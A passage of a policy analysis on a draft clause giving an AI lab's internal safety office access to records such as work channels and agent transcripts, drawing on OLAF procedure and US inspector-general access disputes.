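This adapts the written authorisation that OLAF's investigators carry, except that management does not see it. OLAF's Director-General must also explain to a supervisory committee why an investigation is still open after 12 months, and the head of a safety office could do the same for old authorisations. Needing authorisation delays investigators when they most want to know who said what. Because the head of the office approves the office's own searches, the check depends on the panel reading the file.

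Paragraph 1 covers only work channels, not personal phones. Balesni reported that his former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones, and staff who fear a safety office will tell it less. Because of this limit, some people will presumably move awkward conversations to their own phones, and the office will lose access to those conversations.

The last difficulty is that some item on the list of objects will soon sound dated. "Agent transcripts" would have meant little to most drafters a few years ago. General words last longer. POGO's *All Means All* points out that Congress had not amended the language on access to records between 1978 and the 2015 dispute, while agencies moved from paper to databases. But general words alone were not enough to get Cuffari a login.

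Paragraph 1 uses both, and its third sentence prevents a lawyer from arguing that anything missing from the list is off limits. A lab could also move the list into an annex, let the safety office add items by written notice, and require the panel's consent for deletions. Management might respond to the growing list by using the override more often, but the panel could see this happening because every override is reported to it within a day.
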